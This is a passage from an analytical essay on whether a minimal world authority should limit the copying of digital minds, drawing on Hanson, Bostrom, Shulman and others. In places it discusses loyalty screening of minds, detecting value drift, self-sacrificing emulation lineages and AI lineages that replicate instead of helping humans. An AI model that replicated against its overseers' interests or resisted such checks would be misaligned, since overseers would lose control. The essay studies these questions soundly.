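But disarming has weaknesses. A digital mind might do more damage by breaking into computers than with a gun, and the singleton cannot confiscate the knowledge of how to do that. The singleton's guards and engineers might also be copies of a few originals, since Hanson expects a single lineage to supply a large fraction of the workers in some trades. One grievance could then turn many of them against the singleton at once. Hiring from many lineages would reduce this risk but would be less efficient. A lineage might also take control without fighting, by outvoting everyone else or buying influence over lawmakers.

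The singleton could also try to make minds loyal. For distant space colonies, Bostrom suggests sending out only minds with a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, including one requiring them to give any offspring the same desire. Checks on new minds would get stricter as technology improved, bringing the chance of defection close to zero. This would not limit the number of minds, but somebody would have to inspect each new mind before it ran, so every act of copying would in effect need a licence. The power to screen every mind for loyalty would also make a bad singleton even harder to correct.

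So mandate (a) gives the singleton a reason to care about who multiplies, but it justifies a ceiling only if surveillance and a monopoly of force would fail against a large population. Bostrom asks what it would take to be *assured* of stability, a demanding standard that existing states survive for centuries without meeting. A singleton that accepted a small risk could watch for lineages that were growing dangerously strong and act only against those.

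### Miserable minds

Hanson's 1994 essay describes something much worse than low wages. A pirate who steals one copy of an upload could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves in hidden places. The torture would leave no direct physical evidence on a digital mind. Hanson also imagines people using the equivalent of drugs or torture to try to make minds more pliable, restarting the victim from the same saved state for each attempt. He does not advocate this, and he suspects that human values vary enough naturally to make it unnecessary, but he thinks somebody would probably do it if it worked.

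These victims would seldom be a security problem, since slaves on a hidden computer could not effectively rebel if their captor can delete them. Mandate (a) would therefore let the singleton ignore some of the worst things that copying makes possible.

Under mandate (b), the singleton could pursue the pirates as thieves. Its power over somebody who legally makes a mind and then mistreats it is less clear. A night-watchman state normally protects people from assault but doesn't protect machines from their owners, so the answer depends on whether the law treats the mind as a person. Contracts also pose a problem, because an upload might agree that her copies will do a year of wretched work. Each copy would remember agreeing, but a singleton that enforced the contract would be forcing the copies to suffer.

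Mandate (c) covers misery that arises because it is profitable. It does not obviously cover a sadist who creates one suffering mind for entertainment, because competition does not cause that suffering. If the singleton should prevent this too, the mandate should include it as a separate task. The natural rule would then govern how people treat the minds they make, and it would permit any number of copies with decent lives.

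### Would a vast, poor population be bad?

Most copies might be poor without being miserable. Hanson expects selection to favour minds that value life even when it is hard or short. He argues that an upload who makes many copies evidently prefers many poorer copies to one richer one, just as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure. Total wealth would also rise, and he thinks almost everyone could be made better off. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2016), quotes Hanson's book *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for emulation), which notes that nearly all humans lived on near-subsistence wages until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion still do. Ems would be spared much of what makes poverty miserable today. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016) describes Hanson's future as having no hunger, no dirt, little crime, and plenty of entertainment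 for anyone with time for it.

Hanson's position gets its strongest support from total views in population ethics, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing. Suppose a life at the original wage in the worked example has a value of 10 and a life at subsistence has a value of 1, where 0 is a life no better or worse than none. Twenty-five minds at the original wage have a total of 250, and 2,500 minds at subsistence have a total of 2,500. By this measure, copying has made the world ten times better. Shulman and Bostrom make the related point that mass-produced digital minds could collectively benefit so much from resources that they might have superhumanly strong claims to those resources.

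Many people find this hard to accept. Derek Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that, for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. Even someone who accepts it should worry about valuing a life at subsistence at 1. If such a life is worth −1, the same 2,500 minds have a total of −2,500. The copies' own opinion of their lives is some evidence, but it is weaker than usual because selecting minds that want to live on any terms will produce a population that is glad to exist, almost whatever its lives are like.

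On *average views*, the value of a population depends on its wellbeing per mind, which here falls from 10 to 1. These views match a common reaction to Hanson's future, but they have the odd implication that adding somebody with a happy life makes the world worse if everybody else is happier, even when the newcomer harms nobody.

*Person-affecting views* hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. A copy that never runs misses nothing, so the happiness it would have had is no reason to create it. On these views, copying matters only for its effects on those who already exist, which depend on who owns the resources. Suppose the original 25 minds own them in equal shares. Copying takes each mind from 1 in wages and 1 in rent to 0.1 in wages and 10 in rent, about five times as much in total. If outsiders own everything, each of the 25 has only wages, which fall from 1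 to 0.1. A person-affecting view might therefore support spreading ownership before limiting copying.

*Suffering-focused views* give priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness. If one mind in 25 is miserable, growth from 25 minds to 2,500 raises the number of miserable minds from one to a hundred, and on these views the happiness of the other 2,400 does not make up for that. People who hold these views have the strongest reason to want a ceiling, unless the singleton can make sure that almost nobody is miserable.

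Alexander grants that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who are really happy working eighteen hours a day, but he objects anyway. *Brave New World* also has full employment and enough to eat, and its readers see that people value more than material security. Alexander admits his values are "provincial and arbitrary" but wants to defend them.

Alexander also doubts that ems would stay as human as Hanson expects. An employer could give them a permanent simulated stimulant to stop their minds wandering, or take control of their brains' reward centres. He sees this as a step towards what he calls the Ascended Economy. He imagines a battery company that replaces its workers, its inventor and finally its chief executive with machines, and sells its batteries to other companies that have done the same. If this happens everywhere, the economy can keep growing, and companies can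 build factories and perhaps colonise planets, with no people left to serve. This is close to the world of Bostrom's outsourcers, though it could come about without copying minds.

*Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson's reply, argues that Alexander undervalues work. Alexander writes long essays while holding a demanding full-time job, so he is the sort of person an em economy would want to copy, more or less as he is. Hanson adds that breaks make workers more productive, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love and sex help people form useful relationships, so employers who edited all this out could lose by it. Caplan doubts that employers would choose such rounded people. He expects them to copy the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson defends only the early em era and offers no long-term assurances, whereas Bostrom and Alexander worry about where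 competition eventually leads. *Superintelligence 18* quotes Hanson as saying that he cannot confidently call people wrong if they study the details and still want to disown their likely descendants.

This dispute matters most for mandate (c), which requires the singleton to protect what people value but doesn't specify whose values count. On a total view, a ceiling that kept thousands of worthwhile lives from existing would destroy something of great value, whereas on an average view the failure to set a ceiling would do so. There is far more agreement about lives that are worse than nothing. Creating them is bad on total and suffering-focused views, on most person-affecting views, and nearly always on average views. A singleton could therefore forbid the creation of miserable minds without first settling how many minds there should be.

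## Would local limits on copying survive competition?

A national government could limit copying within its own borders, even for reasons that a narrow singleton would have to ignore, such as keeping wages high. If these limits lasted, a singleton would have little need to set its own. Bostrom argues that they wouldn't last. He grants that a local power could steer which minds prosper inside its territory, but if it does this to give its inhabitants better lives, it will produce less than it could, and rivals that make no such sacrifice will outgrow it. Selection would "simply reemerge at a higher level", among the powers, and the restrained ones would eventually shrink into insignificance, die out or repeal their policies. With uploads this might not take long, and a government that expects its limits to ruin it might repeal them before any rival has overtaken it.

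Bostrom makes an exception for policies that maximise a power's total productivity, so a limit on copying could survive if it made a country stronger. Most limits would weaken the country. In the worked example, a country that stopped at 25 minds instead of 2,500 would produce only a tenth of what it could.

Shulman describes competition within and between countries. In a country where minds live at subsistence, a lineage with even a modest productivity advantage can outbid the others for hardware until they can't afford to run. The government could forbid this, but at a high economic cost. If economies double every few weeks, that cost could soon leave the country much weaker than a neighbour that allows such competition. The country might then abandon its rules to keep up. If it kept them, the neighbour might become strong enough to disarm it.

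The neighbour might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers, each of which could destroy the other with a first strike but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. Minds that care about their own survival would not strike first, but copies willing to die for a shared goal might, because the survivors could use the captured resources to build new hardware and run more copies on it.

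MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the argument to legal protections for digital beings. It suggests that countries without such protections could pull ahead, and that more conscientious countries might lower their standards to keep up. Something similar may already be happening in AI policy. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the major powers all endorse responsible AI but postpone or dilute binding rules because they believe they are in a race that affects their national security. This supports Bostrom's point about anticipation, because these governments are weakening rules before any rival has overtaken them. It is weaker evidence about life under a singleton, which would remove much of the military fear behind the race.

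### How fast could shares change?

Suppose a jurisdiction without limits on copying starts with 1 per cent of the world's resources, and its resources grow 5 percentage points a month faster than everyone else's. The ratio of its resources to everyone else's starts at 1/99 and is multiplied by e^(0.05t) over t months. The jurisdiction holds half of the world's resources when e^(0.05t) = 99, which happens after ln(99)/0.05, or about 92, months. With a lead of 50 percentage points a month, it takes about 9 months.

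| Lead in growth rate | Time to hold 50% | Time to hold 90% | Time to hold 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 460 years | 679 years | 919 years |
| 5 points a month | 92 months | 136 months | 184 months |
| 50 points a month | 9 months | 14 months | 18 months |

A jurisdiction's starting share of resources matters little. One that began with a millionth of the world's resources and grew 5 percentage points a month faster than the rest would hold half of them after 23 years.

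But the lead has to last, and copying alone cannot sustain it. Suppose 2,500 minds share 10,000 units of resources, so that each has 4 units, as the original 25 minds did, and earns a wage of 1. One jurisdiction has 100 units and 25 minds. When it lifts its limits, its population rises to 2,500, just over half the new world total. Its output rises only from 50 to 500 while the others still produce 4,950, so its share of world output goes from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent and stops there. To grow further, it needs better technology or more resources. Saving part of its output to build factories and computers may keep it growing for a long time, but it cannot produce more land or sunlight.

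*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a stronger version of the growth argument. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn output directly into more labour, which produces more output. Growth may then speed up as an economy gets larger, so the biggest economy would grow fastest and could end up with more than 99 per cent of world output.

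Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow as a single economy. In the essay's model, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest, so a large bloc of restrained countries could start with an advantage over a small unrestrained one. New technology would probably also spread, according to the essay. China and Japan once grew faster than the United States partly because they could adopt inventions that others had already paid to develop, and the essay tentatively concludes that a leader would need a large, coordinated effort to prevent this in future. A restrained country could likewise adopt what a more populous neighbour invents, so its people might grow richer even as its share of the world economy fell.

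### Losing a share and losing what one has

The unrestrained jurisdiction in the 92-month calculation can grow without taking anything from the others. Suppose it grows from 1 unit to 99 while the others together stay at 99. Their share falls from 99 per cent to half, but they keep the same land, people and income.

Bostrom's distinction between minds that die out and minds whose share merely shrinks also applies to jurisdictions. A jurisdiction with a shrinking share can keep its limit on copying unless a faster-growing one takes what it needs or makes the limit useless. The faster-growing jurisdiction could conquer it, claim resources that nobody owns yet, or undercut its workers with cheaper labour. Bostrom's argument depends on whether at least one of these would work.

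According to Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, competition for land seems to have driven the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations, and they tended to win when the two groups fought. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. The larger population that replaced them was worse off, because early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. But some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because, for most of history, farmers could not reach them by sea.

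A singleton with mandate (a), security alone, would protect a small jurisdiction much as the sea protected the islanders, but it would also protect the unrestrained jurisdiction. A commenter on *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, an online posting of the Forethought essay, argues that even a small nation with a large enough head start in AI could outgrow everyone else, provided the others neither attack it nor impose a very strict embargo. Under mandate (a), other nations could not attack it, but they could still refuse to trade.

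Conquest could also be peaceful. Bostrom warns that powerful groups might rob others by influencing legislation. In the example with 10,000 units of resources, the unrestrained jurisdiction has 9 per cent of world output but slightly more than half of the minds. If the singleton were a republic with one vote per mind, this jurisdiction could outvote everyone else and abolish their limits on copying. Other jurisdictions would foresee this and might start copying to protect their votes. The constitution could prevent this by giving each jurisdiction a fixed number of seats, without limiting how many minds anyone made.

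Unclaimed resources are harder to deal with. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Forethought argues that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by seizing the rest of that energy. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of the solar system, or over 90 per cent if being first matters enough. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) considers other star systems, which may be so easy to defend that whoever receives one at the start keeps it forever. Giving systems to whoever claims them first would favour the most powerful groups, and auctioning them would favour the richest. Either method could favour jurisdictions that had copied digital minds freely.

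Mandate (a) does nothing about this unless the race turns violent. Mandate (b), which adds property and contracts, protects resources only after somebody owns them, so the singleton also needs a rule for initial ownership. It could assign fixed shares to existing jurisdictions before the race begins. It should not base the shares on population, since every jurisdiction would then have a reason to make as many copies as possible before the count.

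Even without such a rule, a jurisdiction that gets nothing in space still has its land and laws. Bostrom would count the lost opportunity as a disaster, which matters under mandate (c), but that loss doesn't show that local limits would collapse.

Neither (a) nor (b) stops competition from cheap labour abroad. If a copy abroad will work for 0.1, employers in a restrained country will not pay a resident 1 for anything a copy can do over a network. Movable resources such as chips and machines would also leave, because a unit of resources earns its owner 0.25 in rent at home, where there are few minds to use it, and 2.5 abroad. Wages in the restrained country could fall close to subsistence even if nobody there had made a copy.

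Whether residents become poor depends on what they own. If they own the country's resources in equal shares, they gain more in rent than they lose in wages. If they have only their wages, they can ask their government to ban imported work and keep machines in the country. They would then earn what they did before, like the workers in Restrepo's zone without AI. This would lower output, because no country produces everything it needs. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output to a third of its previous level. In the worked example, a third of the old wage is still more than three times subsistence.

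Mandate (b) could make such a ban harder to keep. If the singleton went beyond keeping the peace and enforced every contract between willing parties, wherever they lived, an employer could hire foreign copies in defiance of local law. To avoid this, the singleton would have to let each jurisdiction decide which contracts are valid on its territory.

A government might also repeal its limits voluntarily. In the worked example, landowners' rents rise tenfold when copying is free, and landowners could spend some of that expected gain on lobbying. Countries do sometimes forgo such gains, though. Assadi points out that many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and relaxing the rules could make them more competitive. He warns that this freedom may not last, because people can afford such choices only while incomes are far above subsistence,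 and because technology has kept changing, leaving selection little time to act on institutions. But a country that successfully limited copying would still have high incomes, so its people could afford to keep the limit.

Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest in a world without a singleton, where a power that limits copying can lose everything to a stronger neighbour. He may be right that such powers need a singleton to protect them, but that doesn't mean the singleton must set the limits itself. Once it prevents jurisdictions from being taken over by force or by vote, they can choose to limit copying and accept the remaining disadvantages.

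### Could lineages limit themselves?

A lineage might limit copying better than a state could, since its members start with the same values and may live in many countries. Shulman uses the word "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He thinks suitable people already exist. In one survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys them and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Someone who holds that view might not mind being deleted if a recent copy could carry on. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects.

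Shulman expects superorganisms to spend heavily on training and improving their members, and they can recover this money only if nobody floods the market with copies. While a software company relies on copyright to prevent piracy, a superorganism could refrain from making too many copies of itself, because all its members want it to prosper.

If one lineage supplied all the labour in the worked example, its profit would be the number of copies multiplied by the gap between the wage and the running cost of 0.1. That gap is zero at 2,500 copies, the unregulated population. Profit is highest at 625 copies, when each copy earns 0.2 and the lineage makes a total profit of 62.5 units. A lineage with no competitors would therefore stop at a quarter of the unregulated population out of self-interest, and selection would favour this sort of limit.

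Competition quickly weakens local limits on copying. If n equally skilled lineages each choose how many copies to make, taking the others' numbers as given, the wage is s/(1 − 1/(2n)), where s is the running cost. If s is 0.1, the wage is 0.133 with two lineages, a third above subsistence, and 0.105 with ten. A few lineages that dominated a trade might keep wages up for a while, but newcomers with similar skills could enter and bring them down. Higher wages also wouldn't necessarily mean that a lineage's members lived well. Shulman expects a superorganism to spend its profits on experiments and other projects, and members who would die for the group might also live at subsistence for it.

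Hanson doubts that large superorganisms would exist. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that evolution and human organisations achieve shared values mainly on small scales. The parts of one brain share values more than the members of a family or species do, and the members of a team or firm share them more than the citizens of a nation do. As the parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may drift apart, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

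Shulman's remedy is to keep replacing each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state. Hanson replies that this would sacrifice innovation. Copies that spend years on different tasks learn different things, which may be hard to merge. The single version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson also notes that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to work in loyal teams. If minds could easily be more loyal, evolution might already have made them so, and increasing their loyalty further could make them less mentally agile.

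Checking for drift may be easier than Hanson fears. Forethought suggests that an institution run by AI could store its original version and reload it periodically to check whether later versions still hold the original goals. This would help detect drift, but the institution would still have to choose between deleting a specialist whose values had changed and tolerating the change.

Hanson proposes relying on ordinary property, contracts and trade instead. An emulation can agree to the terms of its life before anyone creates it, including how much it starts with and that it will end when it can no longer pay. Emulations need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft and enslavement by other lineages, and applying the same rights within a lineage would take little extra effort. Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained mind might do all the work for some tasks, and that they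 would coordinate a little better than strangers, but he sees no reason for this coordination to spread to a whole civilisation.

Contracts could limit copying with much less agreement than a superorganism requires. Before a copy starts running, it could promise to make no further copies without the lineage's consent. The promise would still bind it even if it came to disagree with its relatives about everything else. A singleton with mandate (b) would enforce such a promise, while one with mandate (a) would leave the lineage to enforce it alone. But neither a lineage's shared values nor its contracts bind other lineages. Lineages can limit their own copying for their own profit, but they are poorly placed to protect the incomes of digital minds in general.

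### Alternatives to central control

Wei Dai's *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* responds to Hanson's claim that average living standards will probably be close to subsistence in the long run. It lists six ways humanity might avoid this. In one, a singleton controls the population of the whole world. In another, which Dai calls "strong security", defensive weapons or deterrence let nations, and perhaps even tribes and families, limit their own populations while keeping out invaders and immigrants. A singleton with mandate (a) could provide this security even if weapons favoured attackers.

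Hanson replies in the comments that strong security could keep the median income high in nations that limit population, but not in the world as a whole. In the example with 10,000 units of resources, the restrained jurisdictions still have 99 per cent of the resources, and their 2,475 minds still earn 1 each. But the unrestrained jurisdiction now has 2,500 minds earning 0.1 each, so the world's median mind lives at subsistence, though the average wage is about 0.55. Local limits can therefore fully protect the incomes of those who live under them while most of the world's minds are poor. Whether a singleton should do something about that depends on its mandate.

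Dai also suggests that limits might make nations stronger. A nation's power depends on its mix of people and machines, so one that spends too much on raising people may fall behind. Dai believes this is why China adopted its one-child policy. If Dai is right, competition would favour limits on population, the exception Bostrom allows for.

In the worked example, however, this would not keep wages up. Suppose a nation wants to maximise the output left for weapons and machines after paying its minds' running costs. With 100 units of resources, it has 187.5 units left at 625 minds, 250 at 2,500, and 207 at 5,000. It does best with 2,500 minds, the number at which the wage falls to subsistence. Dai adds that in peacetime the nation could spend the income from its machines on consumer goods. If it shared the remaining 250 units equally among the minds, each would have twice its subsistence income,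 but the nation would have nothing left to invest or spend on defence.

The remaining scenarios seem less dependable. Economic growth might continue without limit, if physics or the nature of value allows it. People might adopt ideas that lead them to spend their resources on spreading those ideas instead of having children. A commenter replies that ideas that lead people to have children and pass on their beliefs would then have an advantage, and that copying would increase it, since each copy starts with the original's beliefs. Wars, diseases, natural disasters or aliens might also regularly reduce the population, but a singleton that prevented war would remove one of these checks.

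Assadi organises the question around what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He names three conditions that might prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among many independent actors, or a strong advantage for defenders. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all of them are absent, its probability is at least

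P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Somebody who put these at 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 must accept a probability of at least 29 per cent. Assadi does not endorse particular numbers. He wants to show that to dismiss the danger, one must be very confident that some condition will hold. If a singleton counts as a world government, the formula gives a lower bound of zero. This offers little reassurance, because a world government only makes it possible to avoid an evolutionary future, and a minimal one might choose not to act.

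Coordination without a central authority has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit the number of fishing licences. They divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day so that everyone got a turn at the best places. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Assadi cites a larger example, the international campaign to restrict CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

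An agreement on copying would be harder to keep, partly because a jurisdiction that limits copying makes a sacrifice while others share the benefits. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a similar problem for AI lineages that can either spend resources on helping humans or use everything to replicate. Helping cannot spread if all lineages benefit from it equally, because those that don't help replicate faster. It can spread if humans specifically reward the lineages that help. For example, if all copies of a system fail together, people may choose to restore the lineages that had been useful to them. But identifying and rewarding the helpers takes effort that people can leave to others, so the rewards may disappear too. If an authority imposes good behaviour and later withdraws its restrictions, the behaviour gradually erodes unless something continues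 to reward it.

By the same reasoning, a treaty on copying should reward its members, perhaps with access to a large shared market. It also needs a way to hold them to their promises. Independent states lack one, and Assadi illustrates the problem with two countries that agree the stronger would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid war by dividing the disputed resources in that proportion, but the weaker country has no guarantee that its rival, once richer, won't demand more. Assadi suggests that states could place large deposits in escrow or build robots together to enforce their treaties. But building such machines with an adversary is risky. In a 2015 programming contest based on nuclear disarmament, the winner wrote inspection software that looked legitimate but could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

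A minimal singleton could make such a treaty easier to keep. Under mandate (a) it would stop a stronger member from using force to demand more, and under mandate (b) it could enforce the treaty as it would any other contract. The members would choose the limit, and it would apply only to them. A jurisdiction that refused to join could go on copying, and even one with a millionth of the world's resources might eventually outgrow all the members. The members could refuse to trade with it, and if it outgrew them anyway, the singleton would protect them from attack.

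## Would secure property be enough without limits on copying?

Jurisdictions need a treaty on copying only if one group's copies can harm another group, and secure property might prevent most of that harm. Suppose everything of value has an owner, and the singleton enforces ownership perfectly and does nothing else. A lineage that copies itself then has to run its copies on its own land, energy and computers. If it grows tenfold, each member has a tenth as much, and the neighbours have what they had before. A singleton with mandate (b), which covers security, property and contracts, already has the power to enforce ownership in this way.

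The copies would also have little to complain about if, as Hanson proposes, they had agreed in advance to stop running when they could no longer pay. *Shulman On Superorgs* compares such copies to farmers, who have long faced starvation if they could not get enough food from their own land, and often lost out to neighbours who used land more efficiently. Unlike the copies, the farmers never agreed to this.

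Hanson argued that some people will always pass on an inclination to double their numbers at least every century. He concluded that human incomes must fall towards subsistence, because economic growth must eventually be slower than that. Bryan Caplan agreed on Econlib in 2009 that average income would fall, but argued that individual families could avoid this. A family can raise its own income per head by having fewer children. If it fears that other people's children will push down its own children's wages, it can put the money it saves into a trust that owns land, capital and other assets that become more valuable as the population grows. Its descendants will make up a shrinking share of the population, but their number need not fall. Hanson had given similar advice in 1994, telling people who do not want to be widely copied to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage".

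*Re: The Poor Masses*, a post on the Extropians mailing list, argues that everyone should have enough wealth of their own to survive on. Rational people would then have no more children than their holdings could support. For digital minds, the law could go further and treat all the copies of one original as a single citizen. The lineage would have the same number of votes and the same share of any public income whether it had one member or a billion. It would decide for itself how many copies to run, and whether to have a few fast ones or many slow ones.

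This arrangement has trouble with copies that want to leave, perhaps because they have changed or because their relatives abuse them. If a copy that leaves gets a vote and an income of its own, a lineage can multiply its entitlements by sending copies out. The singleton could set a quota on departures, but it would then be deciding how many new citizens copying may create. It could instead let each copy leave with only its share of the lineage's entitlements. This would make a quota unnecessary, but a copy from a lineage of a billion would leave with almost nothing.

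### Two lineages and a guaranteed income

Suppose two lineages each receive 500 units of income a year from resources they own, and running a mind for a year costs 1 unit. One lineage stays at five members, who have 100 units each. The other copies itself until it has 500 members with 1 unit each and cannot afford any more, but this takes nothing from the first lineage.

Now suppose the singleton guarantees every mind 2 units. The 500 copies are entitled to 1,000 units but have only 500, so the singleton must take the other 500 from the first lineage. That is the first lineage's whole income, so nothing is left to provide the 10 units guaranteed to its five members.

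The guarantee also makes copying profitable, since a new copy needs 1 unit to run and receives 2. A guarantee of 1 unit, just enough to keep a mind running, would remove the profit but still allow a lineage to copy itself at other people's expense.

| Members of the copying lineage | Units taken from the restrained lineage | Units left for each of its five members |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 100 |
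| 600 | 100 | 80 |
| 750 | 250 | 50 |
| 995 | 495 | 1 |

The last row has 1,000 minds, all at subsistence. The copying lineage gets there in less than one doubling.

Guaranteeing each of N minds a minimum of g units costs gN, which cannot exceed total income. Free copying lets N grow exponentially, but total income cannot keep up because resources are finite. A society therefore cannot keep both free copying and the guarantee indefinitely, however small g is.

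It might have to choose quickly. Suppose the guarantee takes 1 per cent of all income at first, and the number of recipients doubles every week. If income stays the same, the guarantee takes all of it in less than seven weeks. If the economy doubled every year, this would happen only a day later. The copies' own work would delay it more. If output grows with the square root of the population, as in the earlier example, the money lasts about 13 weeks. If recipients multiplied only as fast as AI computing capacity has recently grown, about 3.3-fold a year, a constant income would last just under four years. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think that a universal safety net would require rules on reproduction in the short run, whereas among humans it would require them only in the very long run.

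Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income to which digital minds have at least as strong a claim as humans. Equal payments would have to fall below what a human needs to survive, towards what a digital mind needs. If the government instead tried to benefit everyone equally, most of the money would go to digital minds because they are so cheap to keep alive. A sum that bought a human one more day might buy a digital mind a year. To avoid both outcomes, they argue, a society would have to favour humans over digital minds, restrict the reproduction of digital minds, or do some of each.

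The singleton can keep a guarantee without limiting copying if new copies do not add to the number of recipients. It could promise 200 units to each lineage instead of 2 to each mind, or give some land to everyone alive on a certain date. Copying would not increase what the singleton owes under either promise, but neither would help a copy whose lineage had already used up its share.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) had already argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* that welfare makes the size of human families a public concern. He pictured a pasture open to all, where each herdsman gets the full benefit of adding another animal but suffers only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so the herds grow until they ruin the pasture. If each family lived only on its own resources, and the children of improvident parents starved, Hardin thought the public would have no interest in how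 many children anybody had. In a welfare state the public does have an interest, because parents can have children at other people's expense. Similarly, the five members of the restrained lineage could ignore their neighbours' copying until the singleton promised everyone an income.

Hardin concluded that people would have to give up the freedom to breed. He argued that appeals to conscience would fail because those who ignored them would have more children, and their descendants would come to dominate. A property-only singleton instead keeps that freedom and gives up the guarantee.

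### Minds that cannot pay

Without a guarantee, a mind that cannot pay for its hardware stops running unless somebody chooses to help. Hanson's 1994 essay describes such copies as "evicted" from their brains and bodies. Eviction is worse for them than for a human tenant, who can sleep somewhere else. The hardware's owner will want it back, and a singleton that enforces property must side with the owner even when the mind wants to go on living.

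This would happen even to emulations that were not reckless. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to become fragile and inflexible as they accumulate experience. Eventually they cannot learn new skills, and once they cannot earn their subsistence, somebody erases them. Hanson suggests that a death can matter little when lives are easy to create. Erasing the last copy of valuable software might be an enormous loss today, but people don't much mind losing one of many copies.

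Shulman and Bostrom are less comfortable with this. A copy may have an adult's mind when it starts running and be able to live for a very long time. If dying young is a great loss to anyone who could have lived long, or is unfair when others do live long, then these copies have an especially strong claim to the resources they need to keep running. A singleton that only protects property has to reject that claim, perhaps for billions of copies.

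A minimal singleton could point out that the copies agreed to the arrangement, unlike Hardin's starving children. But Bostrom and Shulman do not think informed consent reliably protects even an AI as intelligent as a human adult. Somebody could design a mind to consent, or an unusually compliant mind could copy itself until it formed an enormous underclass, because employers would pay for compliance. Every copy would sincerely accept its contract because the market had selected for minds that would. Bostrom and Shulman therefore advise against making minds that will probably be miserable, even if they would be glad to exist.

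The singleton could soften the rule by storing insolvent minds until somebody paid to restart them. If storing a mind cost a thousandth as much as running it, the same money would cover a thousand times as many minds. But the population would grow that much in only about ten doublings, so a promise to store everybody would eventually become unaffordable too. A lineage could still buy storage for its own members, and a copy could insist on storage as a condition of being created.

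### Bostrom's doubts about laissez-faire

Bostrom considers a market solution for protecting eudaemonic minds, which are conscious and still enjoy play and friendship. Anyone who values such lives can pay for them. Governments do not usually see a need to tax investment to get people to spend money on enjoyment, so it is not obvious why they would need to subsidise dancing. In the example, the five members of the restrained lineage could spend their 100 units on dancing every year. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that private spending would be enough: property rights may fail, the owners' values may change, and people may not pay for something that benefits everyone.

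Property rights could fail through a coup, a series of small thefts or unfair legislation. A lineage that lost just 1 per cent of its wealth each year would have 37 per cent left after a century. Eudaemonic minds might also rob their rivals, but Bostrom expects them to lose on balance because they are less productive. A reader of Caplan's post on Econlib doubts that a rich minority could keep its wealth even in a peaceful democracy, because the descendants of larger families would decide that its share was unfair. In the example, the copying lineage has 99 per cent of the minds, so it would have 99 per cent of the votes if each mind had one.

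Fast minds make this worse. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and expropriations continued at their historical frequency, but at digital speed, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. Suppose a society seizes the wealth of its rich once every 200 years of its own experience. If its members think a thousand times faster than humans, this happens about every ten weeks by the human calendar. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that humans would need an "ultra-stable peace" and equally stable economic protections.

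A singleton could secure property rights better than any ordinary state, and giving each lineage a fixed number of votes would keep copying from increasing a lineage's voting power. But the singleton might have to defend a tiny minority's property against almost everyone else for as long as the minority existed. That is a demanding task for a minimal institution, even though it involves no rule about copying. Property rights also protect only what somebody already owns, not the unclaimed resources of space.

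Even if property is secure, its owners may lose their tastes or be succeeded by minds with different ones. For a eudaemonic population to last, its members must live forever without losing their tastes, or pass them on undiluted to almost all their successors. If some members lose interest in play, at least as many other minds must gain it.

Córdoba and Liu (2022), in *Malthusian stagnation is efficient*, give a reason to think a small lineage would stay rich only while its tastes differed from those of other lineages. In their basic market model, families have the same tastes but own different amounts of land. They care about their descendants and choose how many children to have. After the first generation everyone consumes the same amount, and the only lasting effect of owning more land is having more descendants. On this model, five minds with 100 units each would spend their wealth on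 copies if they had the same tastes as the 500.

The paper helps the property-only case in another respect. A benevolent planner who counted the welfare of everyone who might ever exist could choose stagnant incomes and a population with more poor people than rich ones. Competitive markets can produce the same result, which is efficient in the sense that no change could benefit anyone, born or unborn, without harming someone else. But this depends on rational parents who care about their children, and a firm that makes copies for profit may not care about the copies at all. In the basic model, long-run consumption per person is proportional to the cost in goods of raising a child. Halving that cost would halve everyone's long-run consumption, which is discouraging when copies are so cheap to make.

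Minds could try to keep their values from drifting. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which a mind about to change itself authorises a trusted friend, or an unaltered copy of itself, to reverse the change within a certain time. A singleton with mandate (b) could enforce these agreements.

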